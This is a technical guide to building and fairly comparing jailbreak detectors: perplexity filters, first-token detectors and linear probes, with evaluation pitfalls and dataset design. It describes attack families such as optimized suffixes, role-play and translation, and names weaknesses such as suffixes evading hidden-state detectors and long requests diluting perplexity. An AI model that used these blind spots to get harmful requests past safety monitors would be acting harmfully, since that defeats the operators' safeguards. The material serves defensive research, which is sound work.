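# Baselines for jailbreak detection: perplexity filters, first-token detectors and linear probes, and how to compare them fairly

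## What a jailbreak detector does and why simple ones come first

A jailbreak detector is a program that flags prompts that try to get round a large language model's safety training. It gives each prompt a score and flags the prompt if the score passes a cut-off. The operator decides what happens next, such as a block, a warning or a second check by a slower system. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 116 distinct jailbreak attacks and 63 defences, including detectors, in *SoK*, a survey of research up to August 2026.

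A perplexity filter measures how improbable a prompt is according to a language model. A first-token detector uses the probabilities the model assigns to the opening of its reply. A linear probe is a small classifier that works on the vectors the model computes while it processes the prompt. These detectors are simple to build and take little compute to run, so they are natural baselines for more elaborate ones.

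### Safety training and the attacks on it

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. At that stage it will often help with harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Meta's Llama-2-7B before any safety training and got harmful answers to 68.6% of them. Developers therefore train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies, including refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards replies that people prefer, and direct preference optimization serves the same purpose using pairs of better and worse replies. The chat version of Llama-2-7B, which had safety training, gave no harmful answers to the same instructions.

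It began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful set with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues forced the version without safety training to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%, with no change to the model itself. Much of such a model's safety therefore depends on its first few words, which is why the first reply token can be useful to a detector. Newer training may weaken this signal. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method, used for GPT-5, that rewards safe partial answers and redirections where older training taught a flat refusal. A model trained this way won't necessarily open with a stock apology.

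A safety-trained model will normally decline to explain how to break into someone's house. Asked without disguise, that question is a plain harmful request. A jailbreak prompt makes the same request, reworded or extended so that the model will answer it. A benign prompt is one that the model should answer normally. Current models resist plain harmful requests better than the models on which researchers first studied most attacks and defences, according to Mia and colleagues, but jailbreaks still get through. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports vulnerabilities in every system it tested, although one of two models released six months apart took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated that the cost of reliably jailbreaking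 a model differed more than a hundredfold across four leading models. For the two strongest, it found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

An attack family is a group of jailbreak prompts made by the same method. The main families recur in the survey by Mia and colleagues and in the test sets of two detector studies, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, and Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*

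| Attack family | What happens to the request | Known examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimized suffix | A search program appends a string, usually unreadable, that makes a compliant reply more likely | GCG |
| Evolved template | A genetic algorithm varies and recombines the text around the request | AutoDAN |
| Rewriting by another model | An attacker model rephrases the request over several rounds | PAIR, TAP |
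| Persuasion | The request comes inside an argument for answering it | PAP |
| Role-play | The prompt casts the model as a character outside the usual rules | Hand-written prompts |
| Translation and cipher | The request appears in a language or code that safety training covered thinly | Zulu, Cipher |

A suffix attack usually adds a string of gibberish to the prompt. Attacks that use persuasion, role-play or evolved templates are written in fluent, ordinary-looking language. Some attackers also spread a request over several messages, which a detector that scores one prompt at a time can easily miss.

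### One prompt on its way through a model

When a user asks the benign question "How do I kill a stalled Python process?", the chat software first wraps it in a template that marks where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. A tokenizer then splits the templated text into tokens, and the model looks up a vector for each token. In Llama-2-7B, each vector is a list of 4,096 numbers.

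These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the arithmetic in each layer. An attention step collects information from the token's own position and the ones before it, and the model adds the result to the token's vector. A small neural network then processes the new vector, and the model adds that result as well. The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. Because attention never uses later tokens, the hidden state at "kill" cannot contain anything about Python, but the one at "process" can. The hidden states at the template markers after the question can draw on all of it.

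After the last layer, a matrix converts each vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary (32,000 tokens in Llama-2). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token v is exp(z_v) divided by the sum of exp(z_u) over all tokens u, where z_v is the logit for token v. In an example from Chen and colleagues with a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 10, 9 and 1 give probabilities of 0.731, 0.269 and 0.0001.

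The model does this at every position, and each set of probabilities is a prediction of the next token. Within the prompt, the next token is already known, so we can look up the probability the model assigned to it. A perplexity filter averages these probabilities on a logarithmic scale and turns them into a single number, which is high for text to which the model assigns low probability. Any language model that outputs probabilities works for this, including the chat model itself, but a small separate one is a common choice.

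A first-token detector reads the model's probabilities at the last marker of the chat template, where the model predicts the first token of its reply. One version adds up the probabilities of typical refusal openings. Another, which Chen and colleagues developed, uses the probability of the most likely token as a measure of the model's confidence. In their first measurements, on a 7B Llama model, this probability tended to be lower for jailbreak prompts than for benign ones.

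The linear probe takes its signal from an earlier point, the hidden states at one of the model's layers. It multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get its score. The weights come from training on labelled examples, usually by logistic regression. Unlike a first-token detector, which needs only the output probabilities, a probe needs access to the model's internals.

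### Score, threshold and error rates

A detector turns its signal, whatever the source, into a score. Here, a higher score always means a more suspicious prompt. Suppose a detector has scored five jailbreak prompts and five benign ones. The scores are invented.

| Prompt | Kind | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request with an optimized suffix | jailbreak | 0.95 |
| "How do I kill a stalled Python process?" | benign | 0.90 |
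| Request inside a role-play | jailbreak | 0.80 |
| Request with a persuasive argument | jailbreak | 0.70 |
| Request rewritten by another model | jailbreak | 0.60 |
| Question about a cat's medicine | benign | 0.40 |
| Request in Zulu | jailbreak | 0.35 |
| Summary of a news article | benign | 0.30 |
| Recipe for lentil soup | benign | 0.20 |
| Birthday poem | benign | 0.10 |

The threshold is the score above which the detector flags a prompt. At 0.5 it flags four of the five jailbreak prompts, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 80%. It also flags one of the five benign prompts, the question about Python, so the false-positive rate (FPR) is 20%. The two rates together are called the operating point. At a threshold of 0.92 the detector flags only the suffix attack and no benign prompts (TPR 20%, FPR 0%), while at 0.32 it flags all five jailbreaks and two benign prompts (TPR 100%, FPR 40%). In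 practice, a developer sets the threshold beforehand using a calibration set, a separate collection of benign prompts.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the scores without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The five jailbreak prompts and five benign prompts form 25 pairs. The suffix attack outscores all five benign prompts; the role-play, the persuasive argument and the rewritten request each outscore four; and the Zulu request outscores three. The jailbreak prompt therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. A tie would count as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and chance gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that benign prompts tend to score higher than jailbreaks.

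This detector has an AUROC of 0.80, but with no false alarms allowed it misses four out of five jailbreaks, because a single benign prompt ranks near the top of the list. Most traffic on a real service is benign, and even an FPR of 1% would mean 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless prompts. Five benign prompts are too few to measure a 1% rate, because the FPR can only change in steps of 20 percentage points.

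### What a new detector has to beat

A baseline is a known, simple method that researchers run on the same prompts as a new method for comparison. If a new detector needs a dozen extra runs of the model for each prompt but catches no more jailbreaks than a linear probe at the same false positive rate, it adds computation and delay without improving detection.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in user prompts of a different kind from the training prompts. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They did worse than linear probes, which contributed to the team's decision to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* covered a wider range of datasets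 and similarly found that adding autoencoders to a set of simple baselines brought no consistent gain over the baselines alone.

Tehabsim and colleagues compared five jailbreak detectors on twelve attack families and four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. MTK follows a prompt's hidden states from layer to layer and compares them with those of 1,600 stored prompts, GradSafe uses gradients, and HiddenDetect checks the hidden states for signs of refusal. The other two are a linear probe and windowed perplexity, which takes the highest perplexity in any short stretch of the prompt. The table gives the average TPR over the twelve families at a 1% FPR budget.

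| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTK | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 8.5% |

The probe came first on three models but fell behind all three of the more elaborate detectors on Vicuna. On Llama-3, MTK had a higher average AUROC than the probe (0.962 against 0.938) but caught less than half as many jailbreaks. Perplexity performed poorly on average, but it flagged every prompt in one family of suffix attacks on three of the four models, where no other detector flagged more than 0.2%. The prompts in that family all share one underlying request, so this result may not hold for others. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against using the figures as a ranking, because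 they had to adapt HiddenDetect, and also GradSafe on every model except Llama-2. Even so, a paper that tested only MTK, GradSafe and HiddenDetect would have left out the strongest detector on three models and the only one that caught those suffix attacks.

A baseline is useful only if someone has set it up carefully. People who propose a method also choose the competing methods and their settings, and *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) points out that they can easily handicap those competitors without meaning to. It adds that the least careful experiments tend to yield the most impressive results. That paper is about algorithms for training networks, but the same temptation exists in other fields. In feature selection, *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) found that new methods won more often when they were tested on fewer datasets and against fewer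 competitors. In jailbreak detection, even small choices can handicap a baseline, such as averaging perplexity over a long prompt, which dilutes the signal from a short suffix, or training a probe on a badly chosen layer.

Probes also need to be checked against a simpler classifier. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compared probing classifiers for malicious prompts with naive Bayes, a decades-old method, using only counts of words and short word sequences. Naive Bayes came close to the probes, with accuracies between 0.84 and 1.00, mostly above 0.95. On such data, a probe's high score is weak evidence that it has found anything deeper than vocabulary.

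Comparisons often also include methods that need more computation: guard models, separate language models trained to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe; methods such as SmoothLLM, which run the model on several altered copies of the prompt; and gradient methods such as GradSafe. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares its approach with SmoothLLM, perplexity and a classifier on the probabilities of the first few reply tokens. Whoever proposes a new detector has to rerun the baselines on the same models and prompts rather than copy figures from earlier papers, because studies differ in what they let the attacker know, how many attempts they allow and how they select cases. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) attributes the difficulty of comparing studies to these differences.

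## Deciding what counts as a positive and collecting the prompts

Calculating a true-positive rate requires deciding which prompts a detector should flag. Researchers have used three targets: harmful intent, where the user wants something the model should not provide; attack form, where the text is built to get around safety training; and attack success, where a particular model gives a harmful answer.

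### One request under three targets

The table applies each target to the question about breaking into someone's house and to two harmless relatives of it. The replies are invented.

| Prompt | Model's reply | Harmful intent | Attack form | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The question without disguise | Refusal | positive | negative | negative |
| The question with an optimized suffix | Refusal | positive | positive | negative |
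| The question inside a role-play | Instructions | positive | positive | positive |
| The same role-play around a request for a soup recipe | Recipe | negative | positive | negative |
| "How do I get into my own house without a key?" | Advice | negative | negative | negative |

Another model might refuse the role-play and answer the version with the suffix. Only the attack-success labels in the table would then change.

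Each target favors some baselines over others. If the target is harmful intent, an undisguised harmful question is a positive. A linear probe trained on harmful and harmless requests then has an advantage over a perplexity filter, which can't distinguish the question from other ordinary English. If the target is attack form, the same question is a negative. The probe now produces a false alarm on it, while the perplexity filter does well if the test set contains many suffix attacks. If the target is attack success, a first-token detector that sums the probabilities of refusal openings is a poor fit. Its score is highest when the model is about to refuse, so it tends to catch the attacks that fail and miss the ones that work. A classifier trained on the reply probabilities of successful attacks doesn't have that problem.

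Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, labelled prompts by intention, arguing that an operator needs to find malicious users even if they don't succeed at first. In practice, their labels were closer to describing the form of the attack. Some of their prompts combined a harmful request with the row of exclamation marks that the suffix search starts from, and they labelled these negative because they did not consider them real attacks.

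In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept only attacks that had succeeded on the model under test, so every model had a different test set. The Llama-2 set had 800 GCG prompts, 300 AutoDAN prompts and none from PAIR or PAP, while the GPT-4 set had 15 GCG and 25 AutoDAN prompts. A difference in average TPR between two models could therefore come from the mix of attacks.

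*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful requests and trained probes to separate the attempts that worked from those that failed. Both classes are harmful requests, so the probes' accuracy doesn't measure false alarms on benign prompts. The labels also depend heavily on the model being attacked. The median attack method succeeded 2% of the time on a small Llama model and 26% of the time on a Mistral model.

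| Study | Positives | Negatives | Treatment of failed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alon and Kamfonas | Attack prompts | Ordinary prompts | Positive |
| Candogan and colleagues | Attacks that succeeded on the model | Ordinary prompts | Left out |
| Kirch and colleagues | Attacks that succeeded on the model | Attacks that failed on the model | Negative |

The same detector can score very differently depending on what counts as a positive. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that swaps other harmful requests into a suspicious prompt and checks whether the model answers those too. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful output, but only 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts.

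For comparing baselines, the most workable rule is to count every jailbreak prompt as a positive, whether or not it succeeds. The labels then stay the same across models, and nobody has to judge thousands of replies. But this rule also penalizes a detector for missing attacks that no longer work. Reporting TPR separately for successful attacks addresses this, provided the success labels are reasonably accurate.

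### How reliable success labels are

Early studies counted an attack as successful if the reply did not open with a stock refusal. Most studies now use an automated evaluator, a program that classifies the attack as a success or failure from the harmful request and the reply. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of these evaluators on two sets of replies that people had labelled.

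The definition of a successful jailbreak varies between evaluators. JailbreakRadar counts indirect, incomplete or fictionalized help as success. StrongReject gives refusals a score of zero and rates other replies on how convincing and specific they are. JADES splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, includes a classifier trained to recognize whether a reply carries out a specified harmful behaviour.

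On the first set, 400 replies that included refusals, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongReject 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%. The second set contained 330 replies without any outright refusals, of which people had judged 73 successful. JADES again did best, at 95.2%. The JailbreakBench evaluator reached 85.5%, while answering "failed" every time would have scored 78%. About a third of the replies it counted as successful were failures according to the human labels. Mu points out that each set came from a paper that also proposed one of the evaluators, so its design may favour that evaluator's definition of success. JADES did lead on the set that came with a competitor, JailMeter, so such a bias is unlikely to explain its whole lead.

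Even a good evaluator can produce a bad set of positives when most attacks fail. JADES wrongly accepted 5.8% of the failed attempts in the first set. Suppose an attack works 4% of the time and an evaluator with that error rate judges 1,000 attempts. It will accept at most 40 real successes, along with about 56 of the 960 failures. More than half of the attempts it accepts would be failures, so a detector's TPR on them would be a poor measure of how well it detects successful jailbreaks.

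Tehabsim and colleagues checked by hand 40 replies that HarmBench's classifier had marked as harmful, and only three met a stricter test of actionable harm. This is consistent with the 88.3% agreement that Mu found, because his human labels counted partial success as success, a much lower bar than usable help. The sample is small, but if it was random, the true share of marked replies that meet the stricter test is unlikely to be above about 20%. Tehabsim and colleagues kept the automated harm labels out of their main results. They interpret TPR as the share of attack prompts detected and make no claim about how much harm a detector would prevent.

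A study that reports attack success should name the evaluator and its cut-off, and have people check a sample, from each attack family, of the replies the evaluator counted as successes.

### Four kinds of prompt

A useful test set needs jailbreak prompts from several families, harmful requests with no jailbreak, ordinary user traffic and harmless prompts that look harmful. Researchers should report results for each kind separately, because a single average depends on how many of each they happened to collect.

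**Jailbreak prompts.** Each family needs many distinct requests as well as many prompts. In the comparison by Tehabsim and colleagues, only windowed perplexity caught the SAA family of suffix attacks. Its 500 prompts all made the same request and differed mainly in the suffix, so they test a detector on only one request.

To fix this, Tehabsim and colleagues put 850 different requests into the same attack template, each with one of the released suffixes. MTK, the detector that follows hidden states from layer to layer, had caught 11.4% of the original prompts on Llama-2 and 0.2% on Llama-3 at a 5% FPR budget. On the new set it caught 11.2% and 0.7%, so its failure was not specific to one request. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%, so the suffixes were evidently what prevented detection on those two models. The new set still has a weakness because nobody optimized the suffixes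 for the new requests, and some of the prompts may not work as attacks despite having the same form.

Using the same requests in every attack family, as Kirch and colleagues did, makes it possible to separate the effect of the attack method from that of the request. Family size also matters when averaging across families. One persuasion family in the study by Tehabsim and colleagues had only 19 prompts, so a single prompt changed its TPR by more than five percentage points, yet the family counted as much in the twelve-family average as a family of 500.

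Some generated attacks come out broken, for example with only part of the text translated or encoded. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) replaces such prompts with valid ones from another attack in the same category. It also excludes the prompts used to tune an attack's settings from the final benchmark.

The plain harmful requests should be the same ones that appear inside the jailbreaks. A detector that flags a request both with and without the disguise is probably reacting to the content, while one that flags only the disguised version is reacting to the attack. When jailbreak prompts are the positives, plain harmful requests belong in neither the TPR nor the FPR. An operator may want them flagged, but a detector that ignores them has not missed a jailbreak.

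Logs of real conversations, such as WildChat and ToxicChat, are a better source of benign prompts than curated instructions or prompt-sharing forums. They still need cleaning, because real users also try jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues generated a reply to each of their WildChat prompts, ran the replies through a moderation system and read the roughly 1,200 prompts whose replies it flagged. They removed 54 jailbreaks, leaving 19,650 benign prompts. If those 54 had stayed in the benign set, a perfect detector would have had a measured false positive rate of about 0.27%, well above the 0.1% at which they wanted to compare detectors.

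**Harmless prompts that look harmful.** *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions, 25 of each of ten types. Some use words with an innocent second meaning, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others involve a harmless target, a video game, a definition, a historical event or a fictional character's private data. The dataset also has 200 unsafe counterparts made with as few changes as possible, such as replacing a Python process with a person in a question about killing. A detector that depends on single words will treat both questions in such a pair alike. In *False Sense of Security*, probes for malicious prompts flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions.

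XSTest is small, and each of its prompts is a single English sentence. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger collection produced with language models. One model wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each one as five prompts that should be harmless but might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe, and about 80,000 passed. The benchmark also includes a harder subset of around 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused, and a set of 600 harmful prompts for contrast.

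The models that vote on which prompts enter OR-Bench wrongly accepted 16% of harmful prompts when compared with expert labels. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the candidate prompts were harmful, 1.8% of the accepted ones would be too, which is more than the share of prompts a detector can flag at a 1% FPR. The harder subset puts first-token detectors at a disadvantage because it consists of prompts that models refused, and a detector that looks for signs of refusal is likely to flag many of them. The subset is a good stress test but gives a poor estimate of the FPR on everyday traffic.

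### Duplicates and held-out groups

Jailbreak collections contain many near-duplicates, because people copy successful prompts and programs generate many variants of one text. If near-duplicates appear in both the training and test data, a trained detector such as a linear probe can score well by memorising them. A perplexity filter with a fixed language model benefits much less, so careless splitting favours probes.

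Exact copies are easy to find, but near-duplicates need a rule. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026), a study of programs that search code for leaked passwords and keys, uses Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. Two samples count as near-duplicates if their similarity exceeds 0.8 when each distinct token is counted once and 0.7 when repeats are counted too. Of 97,479 samples in a standard dataset, only 22% had no exact or near copy. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) adds a useful step by joining near-duplicates into groups. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong to the same group, and a test item counts as leaked if any member of its group is in the training data.

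Jailbreak prompts need to be grouped by both template and request before the split into training and test data. Token overlap will catch a shared template, because two prompts with the same long role-play have almost the same tokens even when their requests differ. It won't catch a shared request, since a request in English and its Zulu translation have hardly any tokens in common. Whoever builds the test set therefore has to record which request each prompt came from and keep all versions of that request on one side of the split. For example, the 1,407 machine-generated attacks of Alon and Kamfonas came from only 67 requests with about 20 suffixes each, so a random split would put most of those requests in both training and test data.

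Splitting the data by request tests whether a detector can handle new requests in familiar attacks. To test whether it can handle unfamiliar attacks, researchers train on all but one attack family, test on the one left out, and repeat this for every family. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does this for prompts that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, and also divides the benign prompts so that training, validation and test don't overlap. In that test, a detector called AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks from unseen families with no false positives. All four families had the same goal, however, and jailbreaks are more varied. Kirch and colleagues found that their probes transferred unevenly to attack methods left out of training.

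Datasets also differ in phrasing and formatting, so if the harmful prompts come from one source and the benign ones from another, a classifier can score well by learning to tell the sources apart. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured this effect in classifiers of malicious prompts by leaving whole datasets out of training. Logistic regression on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.997 on new prompts from the training sources and 0.912 on prompts from an unseen source.

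*False Sense of Security* reports a much larger drop. A probe on the same model, trained on one harmful and one benign dataset, was 99.5% accurate on held-out prompts from those datasets but detected only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench, another standard collection. The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different metrics. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks prompts, whereas accuracy also falls when a new dataset's scores shift relative to a fixed threshold. Training on only one dataset of each kind probably also made the drop larger.

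### Splitting by date

An operator trains a detector on the attacks known today and then uses it on next month's attacks. To reproduce this, Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreak templates. Piet and colleagues recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site and drew ten templates for each day. On average, half the draws favoured templates with many votes, to imitate novices, and the rest favoured templates that were gaining votes quickly, to imitate experienced users. The remaining 900 or so jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, a collection from forums and other sites. After removing duplicates, they had 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks in the collection, but only about a third met their definition of a jailbreak as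 a template that works with any harmful request. Many of the others were role-plays written for a single purpose. When a template contained no request, they inserted a different harmful one each time, so that a detector could not succeed by memorizing requests.

They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. The next table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% for this detector and for versions retrained every week.

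| Training | Whole test period | Last month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First month only | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own verdicts as labels | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Weekly retraining with human labels also reached 99.7% over the whole period, so the human labels brought no further gain. But when the detector started with only a week of labelled data, it caught 97.3% at a 0.3% FPR if retrained on its own verdicts, against 99.8% with human labels.

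The fixed detector's decline looks mild, which may be partly due to the dataset's design. The JailbreakChat portion contains only 76 distinct templates, so many of the later prompts probably put a new request into a template the detector had already seen. Each template's popularity over time is also simulated from votes. Detection dropped much more on kinds of attack that aren't in the dataset. Piet and colleagues tested the weekly retrained detector on two of these, GCG and AutoDAN, and it caught 12% and 9% of the prompts, respectively. The monitor that swaps in other requests caught 59% and 40%.

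One way to compare baselines is to train every detector on prompts from before a certain date and test it on later ones. It also helps to count later prompts that reuse an old template separately, since these mostly test whether a detector has memorized the template.

### Checks for shortcuts

Even after careful splitting, the jailbreaks in a test set may differ from the benign prompts in some trivial way, most obviously in length. A role-play can run to hundreds of words, while many benign datasets consist of one-line questions. Alon and Kamfonas found length so informative that they used it alongside perplexity as an input to their classifier. Using length is legitimate if attacks on a real service are also longer than other prompts. If the difference comes only from the choice of benign dataset, it will disappear in real use, when people paste in long contracts and source code.

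One way to check whether prompt length explains a detector's performance is to train a classifier on token count alone, using the same splits. If its TPR is close to the detector's at the same FPR, the test results aren't evidence that the detector has learned anything beyond length. The remedy is to add long benign prompts and short attacks, or to compare prompts of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares items of similar length to test a detector of unsupported statements in model output. It divides the test items by length into four bands of equal size and reports an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in each. The AUROC for the longest tenth of items was 0.865, but with only 31 items this estimate was too uncertain to interpret. In a jailbreak test, the bands need to be large enough to measure performance at the low false-positive rates at which detectors operate.

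A second check is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only word counts, such as logistic regression or the naive Bayes classifier that nearly matched the probes in *False Sense of Security*. This comparison is most informative on held-out attack families. If the probe keeps its TPR there and the word-count classifier doesn't, the probe must have learned something besides word counts.

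Changing the prompts gives more direct evidence of whether a probe detects harm or phrasing. *False Sense of Security* used a language model to replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes that had recognized at least 98% of the original requests wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. Rewording the harmless requests as well reduced the false positives to between 0% and 17% in the combinations tested. The probes had been reacting largely to the phrasing of requests in harmful datasets. Harmless versions like these are easy to make for any test set, and they belong with the look-alike prompts, where each one that a detector flags counts as a false positive.

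## Building a perplexity filter

A perplexity filter needs no jailbreak prompts for training. It can catch suffix attacks because the search program that generates the suffix picks tokens for their effect on the target model, and the result rarely resembles human writing.

### From token probabilities to a score

For a prompt x of t tokens, Alon and Kamfonas use the standard definition of perplexity:

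PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) )

The sum runs over the tokens of the prompt, and p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 3,000 has a surprisal of about 8 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. Suppose a prompt has four tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.25. Their surprisals are 2.30, 0.69, 3.91 and 1.39 nats, which average 2.07, so the perplexity is about 8. A model that gave eight tokens equal probability at every step would have the same perplexity.

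Taking the exponential doesn't change the order of the prompts, so many programs compare average surprisals directly. A perplexity threshold of 1,000 is the same as a threshold of about 6.9 nats.

The developer first chooses a scoring model. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used the protected chat model. The smallest GPT-2 takes less than a gigabyte of memory and runs on an ordinary processor, and it gives a prompt the same score whichever model is being protected. If the protected model does the scoring, it has to process the prompt anyway, so *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests that a well-implemented filter may add no computation. Each scoring model has its own scale, so a threshold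 chosen for one is meaningless for another.

The program then runs the scoring model once on the tokenized prompt. The logits at position i predict token i + 1, so the program has to offset the two sequences by one position before looking up each token's probability. If they are misaligned, the resulting numbers are all wrong but still look plausible.

The first token needs special treatment because a model like GPT-2 has nothing to predict it from. If the protected model does the scoring, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the template markers come first and provide some context. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) keeps that context but averages over only the user's tokens. Including the system prompt in the average would add the same text to every prompt and weaken the signal.

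GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, so a filter must shorten longer prompts or score them in pieces. The method affects the perplexity. In an example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the same model's perplexity on a text is 19.44 when the pieces are separate and 16.44 when each piece overlaps half of the one before. The overlap gives the tokens at the start of a piece more context. A filter that shortens the prompt instead should cut from the beginning, because cutting from the end would remove an adversarial suffix.

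### Dilution and windows

A long request can lower a prompt's average surprisal even if the suffix is gibberish. For example, if a 60-token request averages 3 nats per token and the 20-token suffix after it averages 8, the whole prompt averages (60 × 3 + 20 × 8) / 80 = 4.25 nats. That is a perplexity of about 70, compared with about 20 for the request alone. A 10-token window inside the suffix averages 8 nats, a perplexity of about 2,980.

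The next table keeps the same suffix and varies the length of the request.

| Request length | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Perplexity of a 10-token window in the suffix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 tokens | 245 | 2,980 |
| 60 tokens | 70 | 2,980 |
| 200 tokens | 32 | 2,980 |
| 1,000 tokens | 22 | 2,980 |

In a 1,000-token request, the suffix raises the perplexity of the whole prompt only from 20 to 22, far less than harmless prompts normally vary. Windowed perplexity avoids this problem by using the highest perplexity of any short stretch of the prompt.

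A program can move the window one token at a time or cut the prompt into separate blocks. Separate blocks can miss part of the signal. If a 20-token suffix falls across two 20-token blocks, each may contain ten tokens of the request and ten of the suffix. In the example, both blocks would average 5.5 nats, a perplexity of 245 instead of 2,980. A suffix is certain to contain a whole block of w tokens only if it has at least 2w − 1 tokens. Moving the window one token at a time removes this problem and takes almost no extra computation, because the surprisals are already available.

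With a window length of 1, the score is the surprisal of the least expected token, so a rare surname may be enough to cause a false alarm. Longer windows average over more tokens, but a suffix shorter than the window is again diluted by the text around it.

### The filter of Jain and colleagues

Jain and colleagues tested both versions on five chat models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, using attack prompts that ended in 20-token GCG suffixes. For the windowed version, they cut each prompt into 10-token blocks. They set each version's threshold at the highest perplexity it gave to any request in AdvBench, a collection of plain harmful requests, so none of those requests would trigger the filter. They measured false alarms on the everyday instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark.

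| Model | Suffix attacks missed, whole prompt | Suffix attacks missed, windowed | Benign prompts flagged, whole prompt | Benign prompts flagged, windowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 0% | 0% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco-7B | 0% | 0% | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 1% | 0% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-7B | 0% | 0% | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 0.2% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.9% |

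The filters caught almost every suffix attack, but they also flagged far too many harmless instructions for an operator to block every flagged prompt, a loss Jain and colleagues call untenable. They suggest using the filter as one part of a larger system, which would pass flagged prompts to another defence or use them to help identify malicious users.

The threshold rule explains much of the variation in false alarms. It uses the maximum perplexity in AdvBench, so the threshold depends on a single prompt and can only rise as the collection grows. AdvBench also consists of harmful requests in plain English, whose perplexity has little to do with that of ordinary traffic. The same rule therefore produced false-positive rates between 2.5% and 16.2%. We also can't tell from these results which version is better, because both caught nearly every attack but had different false-positive rates.

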